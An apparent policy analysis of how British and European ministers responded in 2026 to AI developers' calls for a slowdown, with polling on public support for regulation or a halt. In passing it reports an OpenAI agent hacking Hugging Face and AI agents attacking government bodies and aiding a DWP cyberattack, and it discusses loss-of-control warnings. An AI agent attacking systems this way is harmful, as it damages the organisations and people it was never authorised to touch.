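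Darren Jones, Keir Starmer's former chief secretary, wrote to Burnham asking for a new multinational treaty on AI and for it to be put on the G7 and G20 agendas (Gaydio). But he said that he had never thought "we should ban innovation or scientific endeavour" and that the treaty should provide for the regulated development of superintelligence (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*).

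The government's first visible response to the call for a slowdown was a meeting in Scotland on 17 September, where King Charles hosted technology and AI leaders to discuss the risks. The monarch does not make policy, but the event suited Britain's ambition to be the place for such discussions.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the government's approach to regulation in an article in The Times. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote on 16 September to ask about it. In reply, Narayan (2026) denied sending a letter on AI regulation to Cabinet colleagues the week before and enclosed the article. He called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and told Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

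Narayan was less open-minded at the Labour Party conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the minister claimed Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

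Lawyers disagreed with the second reason. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on its own or licensed material. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to photo agency Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

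That case shows how little the supposed ban would restrain Google DeepMind. British copyright law applies to copying in Britain, so researchers in London can probably help to design a model that Google trains on computers abroad. Training abroad would also get around the shortage of data centres, which the government is spending money to end.

Narayan made his claim to explain why Britain did not need a new law, so it is better evidence of his position on legislation than of support for restraint. Still, if Google DeepMind stopped because it feared it was nearing superintelligence, he would find it hard to complain after boasting of a ban.

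### Burnham at the United Nations

Burnham spoke to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after Norway and Finland published their appeal. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Donald Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

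Burnham argued that Britain was well placed because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reported him saying in a speech that people should listen when the AI industry itself warns of a threat to humanity. He concluded that elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about the technology and not leave them to chance.

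At the Labour conference, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and to develop a global code that would capture its benefits while recognising its risks. This matches another prediction from the race models, that a government with little control over its developer will try to bring other countries together. Amodei had asked developers to slow down, and Burnham's reply, an offer to write standards, left the companies' main request unanswered.

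In November Britain agreed to work more closely on AI with Norway, a sponsor of the appeal that Britain had not signed. On 12 November Narayan and the Norwegian digital minister agreed that their countries' AI institutes would share testing methods, and that the two countries would look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. It also covers computing capacity, defence and industrial policy, so the two governments planned to build more AI as well as make it safer.

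Chi Onwurah, the MP whose committee oversees science and technology, asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an OpenAI agent hacked the platform Hugging Face. On 18 November, Byrne's committee went further and recommended legislation. It complained that the government could not restrict or stop the deployment of a dangerous model, which is the point most relevant to a halt. The MPs were thinking of a company that refused to stop, and did not ask what the government should do if one stopped on its own.

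### The institute's letter and the Liaison Committee

Burnham phoned Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The official account of the calls records no request to slow down or to keep going.

The next day, the AI Security Institute's two directors warned Burnham about loss of control in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times, they also told him that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Burnham asked them to publish the letter.

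Ministers could no longer say that only the companies were worried. If Google DeepMind halted and gave the same reason, its warning would match advice the government's own testers had already given. The letter would make it harder for ministers to dismiss the halt as a publicity stunt, though it could not show whether a particular model was dangerous.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that countries must agree on a basic principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. He did not want to be alarmist and said that the outlook was not "all doom". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for an international agreement:

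- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

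Burnham wants the G20 to adopt new international standards as a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency. Britain will not host the summit until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. The AI Security Institute was to publish details of the standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Trump's speech in September shows how hard it would be to win American support. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) suggests that Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

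Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A developer's halt would therefore have an obvious place on the government's agenda, and the prime minister would be involved in the decision from the start. But the committee is meant to unlock the opportunities of AI as well as manage it safely, so ministers who wanted the work to resume could also claim to be serving its purpose.

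The guardrails would give a developer that halted reasons to expect sympathy. If Google DeepMind could not tell when a new model was going wrong, it would be applying the first guardrail by not building the model. The second would require it to explain what it had found, and the third would let outside experts check the explanation. Burnham did not say whether a developer that failed to meet a guardrail should stop, whether its rivals would have to stop too, or who would bear the cost.

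Much of the rest of the announcement was about security. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and promised a national plan for cyber defence on 9 December. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". This advice implies that AI-enabled attacks will continue and that the country must get used to them.

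### Did any minister back a pause?

None of the British, French, German or Commission statements described here endorsed a pause. The German digital ministry rejected stopping, and Lescure attacked the motives behind a slowdown. Von der Leyen and Burnham avoided the question, although both accepted that the danger was serious.

Burnham's position is the hardest to classify. His official statement does not mention a pause. He wanted developers to be transparent and to work with the institute on standards, which they can do while training the next model. But if humans must always retain control, then someone should stop a project that people cannot control, and it would be strange for him to object if the developer stopped it first.

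Public money also kept going to faster development. In the month when von der Leyen signed the September appeal, the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led an investment round in Mistral, which planned to spend part of the money on expanding its frontier research. A government can want both European models and strict testing without contradiction. Still, the investment supported work on more capable models, and signing required very little.

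### Earlier cases in which companies held back

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its model Mythos from general release was closer to a halt than any essay calling for a slowdown. The British institute had access, and ministers used the delay to warn businesses in the letter from Kendall and Jarvis. They did not publicly press Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

Britain had little reason to complain about a model's restricted release while its own testers could use the model. When American export restrictions cut foreign users off from Anthropic's next models in June, Byrne objected to the delay in British access. The American government made that decision, not a developer, but the objection suggests that Britain tolerates restraint more easily when it is one of the selected users. If a company stopped training, there would be no finished model for anyone to use.

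In an older case, Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features, Apple Intelligence, from customers in the EU. It said the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, replied that Apple was in effect admitting its features would restrict competition. Apple brought the main features to iPhones in the EU the following spring.

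The comparison with Apple is loose, because Apple was worried about a law, not about losing control of AI. But it shows that European officials may look for a commercial motive when a company withholds a product and says it is protecting users. Lescure reacted similarly to Amodei. A developer that halted would be wise to present evidence that outsiders could examine.

### Scoring the reactions

The table matches each reaction to the nearest of the five possible responses to a halt: endorse it, stay neutral, press for resumption, move support to a rival, or turn the halt into a rule for all developers. Because no developer had halted work in September, "press for resumption" in the table means officials argued against slowing down.

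| Case | Reaction | Nearest response | Main difference from a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple withholds AI features, 2024 | EU competition commissioner questions its motive | Press for resumption | Apple objected to a competition law |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Britain tests the model and warns businesses | Stay neutral | Britain had access to the model |
| Slowdown call, September 2026 | French finance minister sees self-interest | Press for resumption | The companies were foreign and still building |
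| Slowdown call, September 2026 | German digital ministry calls stopping unrealistic | Press for resumption | Amodei had not asked anyone to stop |
| Slowdown call, September 2026 | Von der Leyen cites EU law and signs the appeal for testing | Turn it into a rule for all | The rule requires tests, not a pause |
| Slowdown call, September 2026 | Burnham offers to broker global standards | Turn it into a rule for all | He left the pace of development open |
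| Paris declaration, November 2026 | France signs up to common evaluation and standards | Turn it into a rule for all | Mistral can comply and keep training |
| Institute's letter, November 2026 | Burnham proposes four guardrails | Turn it into a rule for all | No company had offered to stop alone |

Half of the reactions fall under "turn it into a rule for all", but only in a weak sense. These governments took up the companies' warning and proposed common tests, standards and reporting, without extending any limit on development. This was comfortable because they could treat the danger as real without saying whether anyone should stop.

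No government in the table endorsed restraint as such, and none moved its support to a rival. The lack of any move to a rival is very weak evidence of how governments would react to a halt, because Europe had not lost a developer and had nobody to replace. The lack of endorsement is more informative, because ministers could have praised Amodei without giving anything up and still did not. They might be more generous to a company that had given up its own revenue, or more hostile because their own country would bear the loss.

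### Why a real halt could go differently

A company that calls for a slowdown gives up much less than one that halts, because it keeps its customers and can go on training while others debate the proposal. Officials could reasonably doubt its sincerity, as Lescure did. A developer that halted alone would be more believable, but its government would have to respond without waiting for a summit.

Most of those who called for a slowdown were American. French and German officials could therefore criticise them as foreign competitors without harming a local company or contradicting its managers. With a domestic developer, they would have to deal with its staff, investors and public customers. Britain's only direct connection to the call was Hassabis, and Google continued to develop AI.

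The timing also makes it hard to tell what changed ministers' minds. OpenAI's agent had attacked Hugging Face in July, before Amodei wrote about a slowdown. By early October, as Breese noted, there were reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In late November, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

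Burnham went from acknowledging risks in September to warning of a tipping point in November. This shift fits the race models' prediction that visible incidents raise a government's estimate of the danger. But the institute's letter, the calls with Amodei and Hassabis and the attack on the department all came within about a week, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The French and German reactions of mid-September, which were the most hostile, are easier to interpret because they came within a week of the essay.

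## What surveys of the public and of politicians show

Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that British voters would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. It is much less clear from these polls whether voters would welcome a halt by their own country's leading developer while foreign rivals carried on. If Google DeepMind or Mistral did stop, ministers would soon have polls on it.

### Support for regulation

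YouGov made the widest comparison, polling almost 25,000 people in 12 countries between August and December 2025 (reported by English, Posthofen and colleagues). It asked whether it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively "even if this slows down the development of AI", or for companies to develop it freely with less regulation. In Britain, 78% chose regulation and 8% chose free development. Germans chose regulation by 59% to 19%, one of the smallest majorities in the survey. Most people in France and the other five EU countries where YouGov asked the question also chose regulation.

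The researchers also asked whether governments should enforce rules on Big Tech at the risk of annoying Donald Trump. Britons said yes by 75% to 9%, Germans by 64% to 11% and the French by 53% to 17%. English and colleagues attribute part of this support to Trump's unpopularity. A British prime minister who backed a halt against American wishes would therefore take a diplomatic risk but probably little electoral risk.

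YouGov also collected the data for Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a philanthropically funded study that advises campaigners on winning support for AI rules. In December 2025, 65% of British adults in the survey thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. Asked to choose between two statements, 78% preferred giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, and 10% preferred trusting leading companies to manage safety voluntarily.

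Diffusion cites two other British polls from 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours stronger regulation, found that 89% wanted safety to take priority over speed, even if that slowed development. *What the UK thinks about AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper that favours faster adoption, found that 39% of people saw AI as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity.

The polling most relevant to a halt comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. Its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% of British adults favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence" and 60% would prohibit AI that is smarter than humans. YouGov did the fieldwork, so the sample should be as good as in its other polls, but ControlAI had an interest in what people were asked. "Halting the quick development" is also ambiguous, because people who agree may want to stop the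 work or only slow it down.

| Survey | Paid for by | Sample and date | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | YouGov | Almost 25,000 adults in 12 countries, August to December 2025 | Regulation even if it slows AI, or free development | Britain 78% to 8%; Germany 59% to 19% |
| Diffusion | Philanthropic funders | 2,911 UK adults, December 2025 | Government powers to halt risky systems, or trust in companies | 78% to 10% |
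| Ada Lovelace Institute | Research institute | 1,928 UK adults, September 2025 | Safety before speed | 89% in favour |
| Tony Blair Institute | Policy institute | 3,727 UK adults, June 2025 | AI as an economic risk or an opportunity | 39% to 20% |
| ControlAI | **Campaign group** | 2,344 UK adults, 16–17 January 2025 | Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |

British support for AI regulation is clearly high. In Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the share of people who said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024. Diffusion presents these figures and two from late 2025, 85% and 89%, as a single rising line. The later figures come from different questions, so they don't show a further increase. The 85% wanted stronger laws instead of voluntary guidelines, and the 89% put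 safety before speed.

### What happens when the question mentions a rival

In YouGov's regulation question, the only downside of choosing regulation is slower AI, with no mention of anyone else getting ahead. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) gave British adults a harder choice, between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if other countries gained. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), published by its parent think tank ITIF, which generally opposes heavy regulation, reports "a similar level of support" for the two options.

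The public favours regulation by almost ten to one when it would only slow AI, but appears much more evenly divided when Britain's position is at stake. The comparison is loose because the polls were more than a year apart and ITIF was summarising a whole survey.

Diffusion ran a cleaner test of wording. It randomly divided its sample into three groups and asked each how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI capabilities. One group saw only that question, while the other two saw it with an added phrase naming a competitor.

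| Added phrase | Extremely or very important | Extremely important | Not very important at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 25% | 7% |
| "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" | 63% | 34% | 5% |
| "before China does" | 55% | 32% | 10% |

The American phrase raised support by ten points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The stated margin of error for the whole sample is 2.7 points, which implies that a difference between two of the groups has to exceed about 6.6 points to meet that standard. The two-point effect of the Chinese phrase could be due to chance, although the phrase seems to have pushed some people towards each extreme.

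Diffusion also breaks the results down by party, though these samples are small. Among people who voted for Reform UK in 2024, the Chinese phrase raised support from 50% to 70%, which is probably a real effect. Among Green voters it lowered support from 39% to 31%, but each group contained only about 55 of them, so that difference could easily be chance.

Although the experiment was about building AI rather than slowing it down, it suggests that a minister who wanted British development to resume after a halt would do better to warn about dependence on America than about a race with China. That argument would be awkward to make in defence of Google DeepMind, because it is American-owned.

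### Why support for rules is not support for a halt

People who want regulation "even if" it slows AI are accepting a slowdown as a side effect and may not want one. Professor Elena Simperl of King's College London drew this distinction when presenting a 2026 survey on AI and jobs. Greenberg reports in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* that she said the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI", but to do it better.

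Regulation also applies to every company in the market, while a lone halt mainly hurts the developer's own country. In Diffusion's survey, 69% thought that relying on American technology made Britain too dependent on foreign powers, and 15% thought it kept Britain competitive. Many of those who want strict rules must also want less dependence. These two wishes would conflict if a British developer halted.

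Trust is another difficulty, because a halt rests on a company's own judgement and most people in these surveys do not want to rely on that. Only 9% of Britons in ControlAI's poll trusted technology company heads to act in the public interest on regulation, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. The rest may suspect a commercial motive for stopping, as the French finance minister did in September.

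Ministers' backing might not add much to the company's credibility. In Diffusion's survey, 80% of respondents distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Independent regulators were the most popular institution tested, with a net favourability of plus 26. The AI Security Institute scored minus 8, mainly because few people knew it, and 54% had no opinion. Its confirmation that a model was dangerous would impress ministers and other developers, but many voters would not have heard of the institute before.

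How the developer described its decision would matter too. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation asked the British public about a range of AI policies, and a ban on new AI research was the only one that more people thought bad than good. Yet a few months later 60% supported ControlAI's proposed ban on smarter-than-human AI. People seem to dislike stopping research in general but to accept limits on a particular product that frightens them. Google DeepMind would therefore get more sympathy for refusing to build one dangerous system than for suspending its research.

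British voters may not think of Google DeepMind as British. "US AI technology companies" scored nine points worse than "AI technology companies" in Diffusion's survey, so some people might enjoy seeing a large American company stop. Mistral, as a French company, could not count on that reaction in France if it halted. But of the nations YouGov surveyed, the French were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy. Those expecting a negative effect outnumbered those expecting a positive one by 14 points, while in Germany optimists led by five. Warnings that a halt would reduce growth might therefore work less well on French voters than on French ministers.

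Taken together, the British polls suggest that ministers would do best to turn a halt into a rule for all developers. That would satisfy the demand for regulation without requiring anyone to trust the company. Pressing the developer to resume looks riskiest, because ministers would be asking for faster progress from an industry that two-thirds of the public already think is moving too fast.

### Politicians and employers

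There is much less evidence about politicians. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 MPs for Appraise, an AI policy network. Only 6% believed that existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The MPs' doubts about regulators contrast with the public's favourable view of them two years later. But the MPs answered before the Bletchley summit and before anyone had seen an AI agent attack a real organisation, and the 2024 election has since replaced about half of the Commons.

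*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that 125 members of the two Houses of Parliament, fewer than one in ten, had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. The statement describes superintelligence as an extinction risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Because ControlAI approached the members and they chose to sign, the signatures show that a cross-party group exists but do not measure what the average MP thinks. The statement asks the government to bind companies and does not address a company that halts development on its own.

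Employers are almost as worried as workers about the economic impact of AI job losses. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) draws on surveys of the public, young people, university students and employers, carried out by the polling company Opinium in April 2026. About 70% of workers and 64% of employers were worried, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. Ministers should not assume that business as a whole would demand that development resume after a halt, since many employers buy AI without building it.

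### How much voters care

Weakly held opinions put little pressure on a government. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked adults in Great Britain in June 2026 about the main issues facing the country, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%). In the same survey 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the reverse and 43% thought the two were equal.

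Diffusion argues that AI already matters within these larger issues, since 74% expect it to reduce the number of jobs. It also found that people who had abandoned Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. It concludes that anxiety about AI is changing how people vote, but a single survey can't establish that, because people who are unhappy with the government may be gloomier about many things, including AI. Supporters of strong regulation were more politically active than its opponents, so a minister who dismissed a developer's safety warning would hear more from critics than from people who agreed.

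Fear that AI would cause human extinction, the most dramatic reason for a halt, was not widespread in 2025. YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. English and colleagues report that 13% chose robots or AI, compared with 61% for nuclear war and 14% for the death of the bees.

### Polls since September 2026

The warnings and incidents of autumn 2026 seem to have increased public concern. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings in September. Hale (2026) reported on 2 October that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants, in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

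Britons kept using AI tools despite their concerns. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half used AI every week, compared with a third in its survey of late 2025. A halt would not take these tools away, so voters might barely notice it at first.

When the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 British adults, only 19% called AI a threat to humanity, according to InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026). But 34% would give AI agents no control over their lives, and another 27% preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. Burnham's principle that humans must stay in control matches this everyday caution better than it matches a fear of extinction.

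Americans are about as uneasy as Britons. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for their government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

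None of the surveys described here asked about a halt directly. In September 2026 YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, and two weeks later how confident they were that AI companies could control their models, but neither question mentioned a company stopping. To ask directly, pollsters could describe Google DeepMind or Mistral halting while American and Chinese competitors continue, then ask whether the government should support the decision, stay out of it or press the company to resume. They could leave out the competitors for half the sample, which would show how much of the support for a halt depends on everyone else stopping too.
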